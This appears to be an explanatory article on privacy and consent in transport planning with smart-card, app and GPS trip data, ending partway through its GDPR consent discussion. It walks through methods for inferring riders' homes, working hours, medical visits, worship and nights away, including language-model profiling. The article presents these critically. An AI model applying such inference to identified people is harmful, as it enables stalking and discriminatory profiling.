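# Privacy and consent when transport planners use smart-card, app and GPS trip data

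## What trip records contain and how planners use them

Transport planners decide where buses and trains run, how often they come, what they cost, and where shared bikes and scooters may stand. For decades they worked from headcounts, interviews and travel diaries, in which a sample of households wrote down a day's journeys. Fare cards, rental apps and phones now produce records of individual trips as a by-product, and many transport authorities plan with them. These records can also show where a person lives and works, and when they are away from home. This raises the privacy question of how much planners must know about individuals to run a good service, and the consent question of whether riders must agree first. The law also permits such use on grounds other than consent, and transport bodies often rely on one of those.

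### Five kinds of trip record

A trip record is one stored journey, or part of a journey, with at least a time and a place. The most familiar kind is the tap, which a fare reader records when a smart card, bank card or phone touches it. *Improvement to Destination Estimation in AFC Systems* (Huang, Trépanier and Philippe, 2025) describes taps from the French city of Besançon, where the company Keolis runs the buses and trams. Each tap holds the card number, date, vehicle, route, direction, boarding stop and an identifier for the scheduled run. The city has 120,000 people, and two weeks of June 2024 produced more than 750,000 taps from more than 75,000 cards. The data also include riders who pay by bank card or with a single-use ticket, because the system gives each card or ticket its own identifier.

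Bike and scooter rental records show where and when each rental began and ended, the vehicle number, the customer account and often positions along the way. Ride-hailing records contain the pick-up and drop-off points, the times, the fare and usually the route, and they cover the driver as well as the passenger. GPS tracks come from phone apps, such as journey planners and cycling apps, that store a position every few seconds or minutes. They include the walk to the stop and the last stretch to the front door, which fare readers do not record.

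Location panels also use phone data. A data company collects positions from many people's phones through their apps, infers trips from those positions, and scales the sample up to represent the whole population. Panels appeal to planners who want to know why people don't take the bus, because the data covers drivers and pedestrians who never use a fare reader.

### Three taps, stored three ways

Take an invented rider who travels to a hospital on two buses and comes home on a third. The fare system first stores the day like this:

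| Card number | Time, Tuesday 4 March | Route | Boarding stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6041 7723 | 07:52 | 12 eastbound | Mill Lane |
| 6041 7723 | 08:14 | 5 northbound | Station Square |
| 6041 7723 | 17:36 | 30 westbound | Hospital |

These are linked records: they share an identifier, so anyone who holds them can put the day together. They are also personal data, meaning information about a person whom somebody can identify. The rows contain no name, but the operator may hold one in the card account, and a bank certainly holds one for a bank card. (Legal systems draw the exact boundary of personal data differently.)

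Before analysis, many operators replace the card number with a code:

| Code | Time, Tuesday 4 March | Route | Boarding stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| K7Q2 | 07:52 | 12 eastbound | Mill Lane |
| K7Q2 | 08:14 | 5 northbound | Station Square |
| K7Q2 | 17:36 | 30 westbound | Hospital |

In pseudonymised trip data, a code replaces the card number, so trips made with the same card are still linked. Anyone who holds the key matching codes to cards can reverse this step. A colleague who saw a rider board at Mill Lane and leave the hospital could pick out that rider's records without the key.

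The last version keeps only totals:

| Stop and route | Quarter-hour | Boardings |
|---|---|---|
| Mill Lane, 12 eastbound | 07:45–08:00 | 23 |
| Station Square, 5 northbound | 08:00–08:15 | 61 |
| Hospital, 30 westbound | 17:30–17:45 | 38 |

Each row is a count or average over many trips. The rider is included in the counts of 23, 61 and 38, but nothing links the three counts.

Data is anonymous if nobody could identify a person from it by means they are reasonably likely to use. Combining records into counts does not always make them anonymous. If the first row showed one boarding instead of 23, it would describe one person's morning. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs New York's subway and buses, published a table of travel-time changes by census tract, a small area used in the census, and one row covers a single passenger.

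Transport bodies do not always distinguish strictly between anonymised and pseudonymised data. The MTA's *Where is everybody on the subway going?* (2024) explains that analysts scramble card numbers "to anonymize the data" and then link each card's successive entries. This data is pseudonymised, because each card's entries can still be linked.

### Estimating where a rider got off

Planners can use boarding counts to see how busy a stop is. To judge whether a direct bus to the hospital would serve passengers there better than two buses, they also need to know where those passengers are going. Many bus systems record only where passengers board. Dutch passengers check out as well as in, so their records include both ends of the trip. Elsewhere, planners estimate where a rider got off from the rider's next boarding, assuming that people usually start their next trip near where the last one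 ended.

With the invented rider, the estimate runs as follows.

1. Find the boarding stop. Some fare readers store a time and a vehicle but no place. New York City Transit, the MTA's subway and city bus division, had this problem, and *Development of Application for Estimating Daily Boarding and Alighting Counts* (2015) describes the remedy: software matched fare data with the tracked positions of the buses, for about 2.8 million trips a day on 218 routes.
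2. List every stop still ahead. For the 07:52 tap, these are the stops after Mill Lane on route 12 eastbound.
3. Look up the same card's next boarding, which is Station Square at 08:14, and choose the listed stop nearest to it. Suppose that is Market Street, 150 metres away.
4. Accept the choice only if the distance is walkable. If V is the set of stops still ahead and b is the next boarding stop, the estimate is the stop z in V with the smallest distance d(z, b), provided that d(z, b) is less than a limit M.
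5. For the last trip of the day, use the day's first boarding as the clue. Route 30 passes Mill Road, 250 metres from Mill Lane, so the rider probably got off there. If that fails, try the first boarding of the next day.
6. Join rides that belong together. If the tracked bus reached Market Street at 08:09, the rider changed buses within five minutes, and the morning is one journey from Mill Lane to the hospital.

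The limits are a matter of judgement. Huang and colleagues set M at one kilometre. *Optimization Models for Estimating Transit Network Origin-Destination Flows with AVL/APC Data* (2019) gives the usual range as 400 to 2,000 metres. It uses a quarter of a mile and counts a gap of up to 30 minutes as a change of bus. With higher limits, more trips can be assigned a destination, but more of those destinations are wrong.

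Planners can estimate where riders get off by assuming that they start each new trip that day where the last one ended, and finish the day where they began it. *Origin and Destination Estimation in New York City* checked these assumptions against travel diaries and found that both held for 90 per cent of subway users. This evidence comes from a subway with fixed stations, and the method has more room for error on buses.

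In a recent test on buses and trams in Besançon, the classic rules, helped by each card's own travel history, found a destination for 83.5 per cent of taps. Huang and colleagues then added rules that search up to a week before and after the trip and, as a last resort, draw a destination at random from those of other passengers on the same line at a similar time. Coverage rose to 99.9 per cent, but this does not show that the destinations are correct, because a random draw always produces one. Besançon has no check-out taps, so the researchers could only compare totals with automatic counters on the trams. The counters registered roughly 20 to 25 per cent more boardings than the cards did, partly because some people do not pay.

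Trying to account for the last few trips can reduce riders' privacy, because rules that search a card's past and future trips need records linked over a longer period. The random draw needs no link to the rider.

### From journeys to a table of origins and destinations

Once each journey has an origin and a destination, the planner groups stops into areas and counts the journeys between each pair. This produces an origin–destination table, the basic working document of network planning. Each row in the MTA's public subway table gives a month, day of the week, hour, origin, destination and estimated number of trips. The MTA's *Introducing the Subway Origin-Destination Ridership dataset* explains that the authority removes card numbers and averages each figure over a month so that nobody can tie a single swipe to a person. The MTA (2026) still publishes the series.

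About 80 per cent of subway trips can be linked to the rider's next entry. The MTA's analysts scale these up to account for the rest. In their example, a station has 500 entries in an hour, 440 of them with a known destination, and 10 per cent of riders do not pay. Each known trip then counts as 1/(1 − 0.1) × 500/440, or 1.263 trips. This assumes that the missing riders travel like the others.

The MTA concedes that the guess for an individual trip "will be wrong a lot of the time", but argues that random errors cancel out over millions of trips. That is true of random errors, but some errors are systematic. A cleaner who takes the subway to a late shift and a taxi home leaves the same misleading record every night, as do her colleagues, and a planner considering a night bus needs data on exactly those journeys.

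Planners can also build the table without linking cards. The 2019 optimisation paper presents models that estimate journeys across a network from vehicle positions and passenger counters, and tests them against linked smart-card trips. An authority that finds these estimates good enough has less reason to keep linked records.

Planners use the finished table in several ways. The MTA decides how many rush-hour trains to run partly from its subway model's estimates of crowding. For buses, *Customer Journey Time Metrics for New York City Bus Service* describes how the authority combines an origin–destination model with bus positions to calculate how much longer than scheduled each passenger waited and rode. The results therefore give more weight to delays on fuller buses.

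The Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA) used a phone-based dataset called LOCUS alongside its own transit records. WMATA's *Market Assessment Methodology Memo* (2023) examines 10,383 trips from Southeast Washington to downtown. About a quarter were by public transport, which took on average 3.4 times as long as driving. On one bus line, the A2, the morning trip took 3.7 times as long as by car. The analysts broke that time into its parts, identified the first wait and the ride itself as the problems, and listed two remedies, more frequent buses or a straighter route. Smart-card data alone could not have supported the comparison with driving, because about three-quarters of the trips were not made by public transport.

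### Queens, 2025

Planners used such data to redesign the bus network in Queens, New York. The old network had 113 routes and about 800,000 riders on an average weekday. Planners decided to reorganise it around riders' origins and destinations instead of adjusting it route by route. The MTA launched the first phase of the new network on 29 June 2025 (*WMATA, MTA launch Better Bus Network redesigns*, Mass Transit, 2025).

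US civil-rights rules required the MTA to check whether its proposed timetable would disadvantage minority riders. Its analysts used fare data from November 2024 to count how many customers travelled between each pair of census tracts, then modelled those journeys under the old and proposed timetables. The average trip became 1.53 minutes shorter for riders from tracts that the MTA classed as minority and 0.95 minutes shorter for other riders. Riders from poorer tracts saved an average of 1.16 minutes, compared with 1.52 minutes for other riders, but this difference was not statistically significant.

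A survey could hardly have supported this calculation. Queens has several hundred census tracts and therefore hundreds of thousands of possible pairs, and a sample of a few thousand riders would include no trips between most of them. According to *Transforming Bus Service Planning Using Integrated Electronic Data Sources at NYC Transit* (2016), planners had relied mainly on professional judgement because they lacked data, and figures for all passengers let them pinpoint low-cost changes to routes and stops.

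The taps don't record race or income, so the analysts took both from the census and treated everyone who boarded in a census tract as typical of it. In its analysis, the MTA attributes the shape of the routes to a 2019 study of travel patterns and to public consultation, including more than 11,000 comments on a first draft that it then withdrew, rather than to the November taps. The documented use of the taps was to test the plan before it took effect.

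The Queens bus redesign has brought modest improvements so far. According to MTA figures reported by Whalen (2026) in *NYC bus network redesign speeds up Queens buses*, local buses are 1.7 per cent faster on weekdays and the new limited-stop "Rush" routes are 4.6 per cent faster. The MTA also counts 124,000 more residents near a bus that comes at least every ten minutes for most of the day. Queens buses averaged 9.0 miles an hour in 2024, so a 1.7 per cent gain is about 0.15 miles an hour, half of the speed they had lost since 2015.

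Good trip records make a plan easier to test but do not guarantee that it will work. Washington's new network opened on the same day, after an analysis at least as rich in data, and has fared worse. *Metro tried to make bus service better*, an article in the local news outlet The 51st, reports about 7 per cent fewer riders over the following year and buses half a mile an hour slower. Both declines began before the redesign, and nobody is sure of the cause. Some of the phone data dated from 2019, before the pandemic changed how people commute.

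### Who holds the records

The MTA has the simplest arrangement, acting as operator, planner and analyst. It collects its own fares and builds its own models. In Besançon, a private operator holds the tap records and supplied them to university researchers in Montreal for the study.

In the Netherlands, more organisations share the work. Keolis' *Privacy statement information management* names the transport companies and Translink, which handles the national travel card's data, as jointly responsible. Translink stores the taps in a separate database with the identifiers encrypted, and prepares statistical files at the operators' request. Translink or specialist firms turn these files into reports that government bodies can use, for instance to decide where a new route should go. Government planners receive totals, not individual taps. The taps stay in the database for up to 18 months. To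 object, a rider must request a form by e-mail and return it.

Rental and ride-hailing companies hold the original records of their own trips, and a city sees only what a permit, law or contract requires the companies to share. The chain from rider to planner is longest for location panels, where an app passes data from the phone to an analytics vendor, which sells an estimate to the transport authority. Few riders could name the company that holds their location data.

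### Decisions about a network and decisions about a rider

Transport bodies use trip records to make network decisions and rider decisions. A network decision sets a route, a timetable, a general fare or the number of scooters in a district, and affects everyone who travels there. It requires totals. Planners may need to link records to calculate those totals, as in the alighting estimate, but they do not need names and can delete the links once they have the totals. A rider decision, such as a refund, a discount, a blocked account or a penalty for suspected fare evasion, concerns one identified person, so it requires records linked to that person.

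Planners can tolerate more error than people who use trip records to make decisions about individual riders. A wrong guess about one alighting stop barely affects a monthly average, but it could cost a rider a refund or bring a fine. When a MetroCard enters the same station twenty times in a row, analysts working on the MTA's subway model conclude that its holder was probably selling swipes, and they leave those entries out when they infer destinations. This is reasonable in a ridership model and harms nobody if the holder was in fact paying for a school group, but passing the same inference to an inspector with the holder's name attached would accuse that person of selling swipes.

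## Working out what the records reveal about a rider

Linked records allow many inferences about a rider besides whether they sell swipes. Some are easy. A month of taps shows roughly where a regular rider lives, and researchers who tried this in London were right about 97 times in 100. Income is much harder to infer, and software that looks for medical trips misses most of them. An authority that wants to know what its own records reveal has to assess each inference separately, because the accuracy of one is a poor guide to the accuracy of another.

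### Facts that need no inference

A card's fare type can directly reveal personal facts about the rider. Fare systems store this type because they charge children, pensioners and disabled people less, and some let police officers travel free. Anyone who can see it can learn that a rider is a child or has a disability, with no modelling and almost no error. Melbourne's released card data included fare types. Researchers use them too. For example, *Profiling underprivileged residents with mid-term public transit smartcard data of Beijing* (2014) excludes every student card when identifying homes and workplaces.

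Fare types are useful to planners. A city that runs fewer midday buses, for example, should know how many of the passengers are pensioners. To find out, analysts can count pensioner boardings by route and hour, then drop the fare type from the linked records.

### Home

Most people leave home in the morning and return at night, and the usual methods of finding a rider's home from card taps rely on this pattern. *You Are How You Travel*, by Zhang, Sari Aslam and colleagues, applies a rule based on it to March 2013 records from the Oyster card, London's travel smart card.

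1. For each day, take the stop of the first boarding and the stop of the last alighting.
2. Count how often each stop appears.
3. Group stops that lie within a kilometre of one another, because a rider may use several stops near home.
4. Choose the group with the highest total and draw a circle of 500 metres around its centre, giving more weight to the stops that appear more often. If two groups tie, take the one that contains the single most frequent stop. If they still tie, make no guess.

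Suppose an operator holds twenty weekdays of taps for K7Q2, the invented rider who went to the hospital on two buses. The first boardings and last alightings come out as follows:

| Stop | First boardings | Last alightings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill Lane | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Mill Road | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Elm Park | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Station Square | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| All stops | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Mill Lane and Mill Road are 250 metres apart, so they form one group with 29 of the 40 counts. The other two stops are several kilometres away. The centre of the circle falls about 120 metres from Mill Lane, towards Mill Road. The guess is right, because the rider lives between Mill Lane and Mill Road.

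The forty counts are weaker evidence than they seem. Where passengers don't check out, the software usually estimates where they last got off from where they first boarded that day, so the fourteen evenings at Mill Road partly repeat information from the fifteen mornings at Mill Lane.

The same forty counts could come from someone who lives in a village eight kilometres away and drives to Mill Lane because parking there is free. The guess that this rider lives near Mill Lane would then be wrong by that distance. Zhang and colleagues concede in a footnote that some Londoners drive or cycle to their station.

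The rule works less well for a night nurse. She works Monday to Friday, boards at Mill Lane at nine in the evening and leaves the hospital at half past six the next morning. On weekdays, her last alighting is always at the hospital, and so is her first boarding, except on Mondays. Over four weeks the hospital collects 36 of the 40 counts, so the rule identifies it as her home. *A Two-Stage Trip Inference Model of Purposes and Socio-Economic Attributes* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses a different rule for Shenzhen, China. Home is the stop with the most first boardings before 3 p.m., and the workplace is the stop with the most last boardings after 3 p.m., if the share exceeds 60 per cent in each case. That rule would identify the hospital as the nurse's home and Mill Lane as her workplace.

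Riders with lives like these had little effect on the London result. The rule produced a guess for 99.1 per cent of 10,495 frequent riders. Of these, 2,493 had answered a travel survey, volunteered their card numbers and given the first half of their home postcode, and the guess fell in the right postcode district for 97.4 per cent of them. A postcode district covers many streets, so the test shows that tap records can reveal a rider's neighbourhood, not their exact address. It also covers only frequent riders, who averaged 73 journeys in the month. Almost a quarter of the passengers in the sample averaged five journeys, too few to say much about where anyone lives.

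Phone positions do not necessarily give better results if the method is crude. In *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?*, Wang, Carroll and colleagues (2026) took a week of positions for each of 5,000 Shenzhen residents and identified which of the city's 648 communities each person had visited most. That community matched the home on file for 71.4 per cent of residents, compared with 0.2 per cent when the researchers shuffled the files among people at random. They ran this comparison to check that they had joined the right files to the right phones, not as a serious attempt to find homes, and some residents presumably visited the community where they work most. The homes on file also came with the data, and the researchers did not confirm them with the residents.

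### Workplace and working hours

Identifying a rider's workplace takes more records than identifying their home, because working people travel to other places during the day and many riders have no fixed workplace. One day at the hospital could mean that the rider behind K7Q2 is a patient, a visitor or a member of staff. If the hospital is the last boarding stop on 13 of the 20 weekdays, it passes the 60 per cent test, and the rider almost certainly works there.

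When Chen and colleagues applied their test to a month of Shenzhen records from 12,979,574 cards, it found both a home and a workplace for only 14.5 per cent. Such a strict threshold protects occasional riders from bad guesses but leaves planners without a commuting pattern for most cards. The researchers did not know the cardholders' true workplaces, so they could not say how often the test was right. They could check their sorting of trips by purpose only against a survey of 5,996 transit riders, where it was correct for 92.7 per cent of trips. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because nine in ten of the surveyed trips led home or to work. Analysts can manage with less data if they bring in other sources. *Combining smart card data and household travel survey to analyze jobs-housing relationships* (2013) derived its rules from a household survey and land-use patterns in Beijing,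 then looked for homes and workplaces in a single day of bus taps.

An analyst who knows a rider's workplace can estimate their working hours as the time between getting off near it in the morning and boarding there in the afternoon, less the walk at each end. Zhang and colleagues turned each London rider's month into a grid of 24 hours by 31 days, and marked every hour as home, another regular place, travel or unknown. A planner can use totals from such grids to time the last bus for a hospital's late shift, but a single grid also shows when that rider's home is likely to be empty.

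### Employment, income and other traits

Zhang and Cheng (2020), in *A Deep Learning Approach to Infer Employment Status of Passengers*, trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to infer from London smart-card records whether a passenger was employed. The network received images of when people travelled, with no information about where they went, and had to find the relevant features itself. An operator that removes stop names to protect riders may therefore still leave enough information to infer whether they are employed.

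The later London work by Zhang and colleagues added places to the pictures and tried four traits. To interpret the accuracy of this or any other study, readers need to know the size of the largest group. If 70 per cent of riders have jobs, a program that labels everyone as employed is right 70 per cent of the time without using any trip data. The table therefore shows each study's accuracy beside the largest group's share. *On Predicting Sociodemographics from Mobility Signals* (Uğurel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of model on travel diaries from the Seattle region for 2017, 2019 and 2023, and the table gives its best results.

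| Study | Trait | Groups | Correct (%) | Largest group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, London | Car ownership | 2 | 80 | 59 |
| | Age | 3 | 76 | 54 |
| | Income | 3 | 69 | 40 |
| | Gender | 2 | 64 | 56 |
| Chen and colleagues, Shenzhen | Job status | 3 | 84 | 70 |
| | Age | 3 | 86 | 80 |
| | Income | 4 | 60 | 61 |
| Uğurel and colleagues, Seattle | Children in household | 4 | 81 | 69 |
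| | Income | 5 | 56 | 54 |
| | Age | 6 | 53 | 31 |
| | Gender | 3 | 55 | about 50 |

The London records, which covered a month of trips for each frequent rider, revealed a fair amount about those riders. In Shenzhen, where the survey covered one day per person, the income model did no better than assigning everyone the most common bracket, although it identified 62 per cent of the riders who had no income. The Seattle diaries include details that taps lack, such as the purpose of each trip and who came along. They still revealed little about income and gender, but they were considerably better for predicting age. When Uğurel and colleagues trained models on data from 2017 and 2019 and tested them on data from 2023, the best result fell to 49 per cent for age and 52 per cent for gender. Travel habits had changed after the pandemic, so a model that an authority buys today will probably become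 less accurate over time.

In the Shenzhen study, the most useful clue to a rider's income was the price of land around their home and workplace. The model largely worked by locating the rider's home and inferring income from the neighbourhood, so any error in locating the home carries over into the income estimate. It would classify a live-in housekeeper in an expensive district as rich.

Wang and colleagues tested how well 18 simple measures of movement in their Shenzhen phone data could predict a person's traits. They scored each trait by the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen member of the group above a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Income above the median scored 0.708. Gender, age over forty and white-collar work scored between 0.545 and 0.559, barely better than guessing. These results come from one week of movement, and longer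 records might reveal more.

Planners have a legitimate reason to want such traits. Phone data show where people go but not who they are, so an agency cannot tell from them whether a new line reaches poorer residents. The MTA had the same problem in Queens and used census averages for each tract instead. Another option is to guess each rider's traits and average the guesses over a district, which cancels out some of the errors. When Zhang and colleagues did this for London's boroughs, the correlation with official figures was 0.75 for the share of elderly people, 0.60 for income and 0.41 for the ratio of women to men, where 1 would be a perfect match. That is accurate enough for a rough map, but the census already provides a better one for most purposes.

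The Beijing study of underprivileged residents followed the same card numbers from 2008 to 2010. It sorted cardholders by whether they had found a job, lost a job or been jobless throughout, and by whether they had moved house. The job categories depend on whether the records show a workplace, so someone who started cycling to work or working from home in 2009 would look like someone who had lost a job.

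### What language models add

All the accuracy figures above come from software that learned from people who had told a survey or a data company their age or income. *HiCoTraj* (2025) describes a method that needs no such examples. It turns a person's positions into a written chronicle of the week, then prompts a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, to extract the facts, analyse the habits and infer the demographics, in that order. This makes profiling easier for a company or a department that holds tracks but has no survey. Such an organisation can produce a profile of every rider, each with a fluent explanation, but cannot measure how many are wrong.

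Wang and colleagues tested whether language models can predict where somebody goes next. For each of 1,000 residents, they gave a model a list of 100 places, including the person's actual next stop that afternoon. The model ranked the right place first in 5.6 per cent of cases without any earlier days of history, and in 18.5 per cent with six days. Adding the person's age, gender, occupation and income made no detectable difference. A simple rule, which picked the place the person had visited most and used recency to break ties, scored 33 per cent. For places the person had never visited, the model scored 0.4 per cent, which is worse than picking from the list at random.

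These percentages depend heavily on which places are on the list. In a smaller group of 300 people, the model was right 22 per cent of the time when the 99 wrong answers were nearby places, and 64 per cent when they were popular places across the city. The comparison between kinds of information is more reliable, at least for this task, and two other language models gave the same result on personal traits. People are predictable because of their own routines. Wang and colleagues conclude that the case for collecting age or income to improve such predictions is weak, and that leaving those fields out does not remove the privacy problem, because the movements themselves reveal something about income.

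### Companions

Taps can also show who travels near whom. In *Understanding metropolitan patterns of daily encounters*, Sun, Axhausen and colleagues (2013) analysed more than 20 million bus trips made in Singapore in one week on 2,895,750 cards, equivalent to about 55 per cent of the resident population. They counted an encounter whenever two cardholders were on the same bus at the same time. A passenger encountered about fifty people on an average trip.

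Most of those people did not meet again that week, but 18.7 million pairs met more than once on weekdays, about 2.5 times each on average. About three-quarters of the repeat meetings came close to one, two, three or four whole days after the previous one, and repeat meetings were more common in the morning than in the afternoon. Sun and colleagues call these pairs "familiar strangers", people who see one another regularly and may never speak. They caution that sharing a bus is not evidence of social contact.

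That caution matters because anyone looking for a rider's friends would naturally start with the same table. Two colleagues on the 07:52 produce the same rows as two strangers. A couple would stand out only in finer detail, as two cards that touch the reader seconds apart and leave at the same stop, on Saturday afternoons as well as Monday mornings. Sun and colleagues did not try to pick out couples, and their figures show how many false matches a careless search would produce. A network planner needs only the number of people on the bus, not which cards travel together.

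### Medical visits, worship and nights away

Medical trips are hard to find because they are rare and look like other trips. They made up 0.5 per cent of the trips in the Shenzhen survey. Chen and colleagues used one model for riders whose home and workplace they knew and another for the rest. The first identified 47 per cent of medical trips and the second 29 per cent, and both tended to misclassify them as shopping or entertainment. These percentages are rough because the test set can have held only about twenty medical trips.

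When a type of trip is rare, most of the trips a model flags as that type can also be wrong. If five of 1,000 trips are medical, and a model catches two of them but wrongly flags one per cent of the others, about ten of its twelve flags are false. A planner who wants to know how many people use the hospital bus can correct for this, but an insurer who bought the list of flagged cards would be wrong about most of the people on it.

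A single tap near a hospital reveals little about a rider, but someone who gets off there at nine every Monday, Wednesday and Friday and leaves at one is probably a part-time employee or a dialysis patient. A fare type for disabled riders on the same card would make dialysis much the likelier explanation. GPS tracks can reveal as much from fewer trips, since they can end at the door of a clinic.

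Trip records can also suggest that a rider attends worship. The four trip purposes in the Shenzhen study were work, home, medical, and shopping and entertainment, so a trip to Friday prayers would have been classified as one of those. But someone could look for worshippers without the model by listing the cards used to get off near a mosque around midday on Fridays, week after week. The list would also include people who shop at the market next door, and the tap records would not distinguish them from worshippers.

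A night away shows up in the records when the stop where a rider last gets off one day matches the stop where they first board the next, and it isn't their home stop. K7Q2 has three such nights at Elm Park, where the rider's sister lives, but a jealous partner with access to the records might suspect an affair. Gaps in the records also produce nights away that never happened. When a London rider's journey ended in one place and the next began in another, Zhang and colleagues assigned half the intervening time to each place. A rider who took the bus to a party and a taxi home would be counted as spending half the night at the party.

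In a March 2012 blog post, the ride-hailing company Uber used its customers' trip records to identify probable one-night stands. It looked for people who took a ride between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m. on a Friday or Saturday, then took another four to six hours later from within a tenth of a mile of the first drop-off point. The post compared how common these pairs of rides were in different cities and neighbourhoods. Uber later removed it. The same pattern would also fit a guest on a friend's sofa, a traveller who slept at a hotel before an early flight, or a nurse on a short shift. Uber published only totals, but it had to label individual riders to calculate them, and only the riders could have confirmed whether the labels were correct.

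DiDi, China's largest ride-hailing company, made inferences on a far larger scale. On 21 July 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, fined it 8.026 billion yuan, about 1.2 billion US dollars. The regulator stated that DiDi had analysed passengers' travel intentions in nearly 54 billion records, their home cities in 1.5 billion, and their business or holiday trips to other cities in 304 million, all without clearly informing them. It also objected that DiDi had collected too much information on passengers' ages, occupations and family relationships, and too many home and work addresses. It listed sixteen violations, several of them unrelated to trips, so it is not known how much of the fine was for the inferences. Its objection to the inferences was the lack of clear notice, and its published findings do not address their accuracy.

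### When the guess is wrong

A wrong guess about a rider can do as much harm as a right one, and the rider is less able to foresee it. Riders can foresee that a travel card might show where they live, but a nurse who works nights has no reason to expect a file that lists a hospital as her home. She will learn of the mistake only if somebody acts on it. Dutch authorities have used travel data to check where students live, and a wrong address in such a check can cost a student money.

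Even a small error rate affects many people in a city. If the London rule kept its accuracy for 100,000 frequent riders, it would put 2,600 of them in the wrong district. Night workers, people who divide the week between two homes and people who drive to the stop would be heavily over-represented among them, and the rule would misplace the same people again with next month's data. The average accuracy doesn't show this, so an authority has to test the rule separately on riders with unusual routines. To do that, it must know where they actually live, and it usually knows this only for people who volunteered for a survey.

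Wang and colleagues tested a language model on 800 people. Its accuracy fell from 20.4 to 15.0 per cent when they gave it another person's age, gender, occupation and income instead of the correct ones. The correct profile improved accuracy by only 0.6 points over no profile, a difference that chance could explain.

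## Choosing a legal basis and deciding when to ask for consent

Once an authority knows what its records reveal, it has to name the ground in law on which it uses them. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, an organisation needs such a ground, called a legal basis, for every purpose, and it must tell people which one it relies on. The United Kingdom kept almost the same rules when it left the EU. Consent is one of six possible grounds, and four of the six matter for trip records:

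- Contract: the organisation needs the data to carry out a contract with the person, such as a ticket.
- Public task: it needs the data for a task in the public interest that EU or national law has given it.
- Legitimate interests: the organisation or somebody else has a lawful interest that requires the data, and the person's own interests do not outweigh it. Public authorities cannot use this ground for their official tasks.
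- Consent: the person has agreed, freely and by a clear action, to a specific use that they understand. They may change their mind at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing was.

### What counts as necessary

Every ground on this list except consent covers only the data that the organisation needs, and the leading ruling on what "needs" means came from a dispute about train tickets. SNCF Connect, which sells tickets for the French national railway, required online customers to choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame". The French association Mousse complained to the CNIL, the French data protection regulator, which rejected the complaint in 2021. Mousse challenged that decision in France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, which referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

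On 9 January 2025, in case C-394/23, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a railway does not need a customer's title, such as "Mr" or "Ms", to carry out a transport contract. In *GDPR and rail transport* (2025), the Court explains that data are necessary for a contract only if they are "objectively indispensable" to performing it properly. SNCF Connect wanted the title to personalise its messages, but it could have used a neutral greeting instead. The Court added that a railway cannot rely on legitimate interests if it did not tell customers about the interest when it collected the data, if it uses more data than is strictly necessary, or if the customers' rights outweigh the interest, for instance because of a risk of discrimination.

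The ruling is about a title, but operators can put the same question to every field of a tap. The usual answers for three common uses look like this:

| Use | Contract | Public task | Legitimate interests | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charging the fare | Yes | Yes, if a law gives the body this job | For fraud control by a company | Unsuitable |
| Planning a route | No | Yes, for an authority | Yes, for a private operator | For extra data only |
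| Selling insights | No | Rarely | Sometimes, for totals | Yes, for linked records |

### Charging, planning and selling

To charge a flat bus fare, the operator needs the card number, the time and proof that the card is valid, but not the stop. Where the fare depends on distance, it needs both ends of the journey. It doesn't need a name in either case, unless the rider claims a restricted discount. Consent would suit this purpose badly, because the operator would have to stop using the tap data as soon as the rider withdrew consent, perhaps before the payment went through. For related purposes, companies often rely on legitimate interests, as the Dutch card-data company Translink does for preventing and detecting fraud.

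Planners cannot use the rider's contract as their legal basis, because Route 12 runs whether or not anybody analyses the taps, so the analysis is not necessary for the rider's journey. Riders do benefit from a better timetable, but a benefit to future passengers is not part of the contract with this one. A public authority therefore relies on its public task, and a private company running buses under a concession relies on legitimate interests. Both must still show that they need linked taps. That will be hard where vehicle positions and passenger counters give a good enough origin–destination table, and easier where planners are studying people who change buses at night, when counts are small and transfers matter. In both cases, the planners should write down which alternatives they tried and how much worse the results were.

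The GDPR also treats statistical work as compatible with the purpose for which the data were collected, provided that the organisation adds safeguards such as pseudonymisation. The law's preamble limits this to work that produces aggregate results and is not used for decisions about particular people. Counting journeys from Mill Lane to the hospital falls within those limits, but searching the same file for cardholders who might be selling swipes does not and needs a separate justification.

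Data protection law doesn't govern the sale of a report of boardings by station and hour if nobody can pick out a person from it, but it does govern the work of producing that report from individual taps. A seller with a commercial motive can still rely on legitimate interests. In October 2024 the Court of Justice considered the Dutch lawn tennis association, which had passed members' details to sponsors for money. The court accepted that a purely commercial interest can be legitimate, but pointed out that the association could have asked its members first. A transport company that wants to sell linked records can also ask, because it can reach riders through their cards, an app and a website, so it will struggle to argue that it had to proceed without asking.

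The GDPR prohibits organisations from using data that reveal a person's health or religion, apart from a short list of exceptions such as explicit consent, and the Court of Justice has extended the ban to data that reveal them indirectly. The law is unsettled on how far the ban covers ordinary trip records. The Dutch Council of State, the highest administrative court in the Netherlands, found no data revealing health or religion in a cinema's card payment records, which contained the last four digits of an account number, amounts and dates. A year of linked taps that includes three trips a week to a dialysis clinic contains much more information. A planning department can lower the risk of breaching the ban by not searching trip records for patients or worshippers, since it needs only the number of people who use the hospital stop.

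### Whether riders can refuse

According to the GDPR's preamble, people do not consent freely if they cannot refuse without suffering for it. The preamble also says that a public authority is unlikely to obtain free consent where it has much more power than the person it is asking.

Public transport seems to meet both descriptions. Most towns have a single bus network, so a rider on her way to the hospital who objects to having her card taps analysed cannot switch to a competitor. She can only drive, if she owns a car, or stay at home. Pressing "I agree" on the ticket machine would show only that she needed to travel. On this view, if an authority asks for consent, the consent is worthless and the request misleads the rider about how much choice she has.

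This argument holds where riders must agree in order to travel, but not where they can refuse and still travel at the same fare. The most direct way for an authority to offer that choice is an anonymous card. If riders can buy one with cash, use it everywhere and pay the same fares as everyone else, then those who register their names have chosen to do so.

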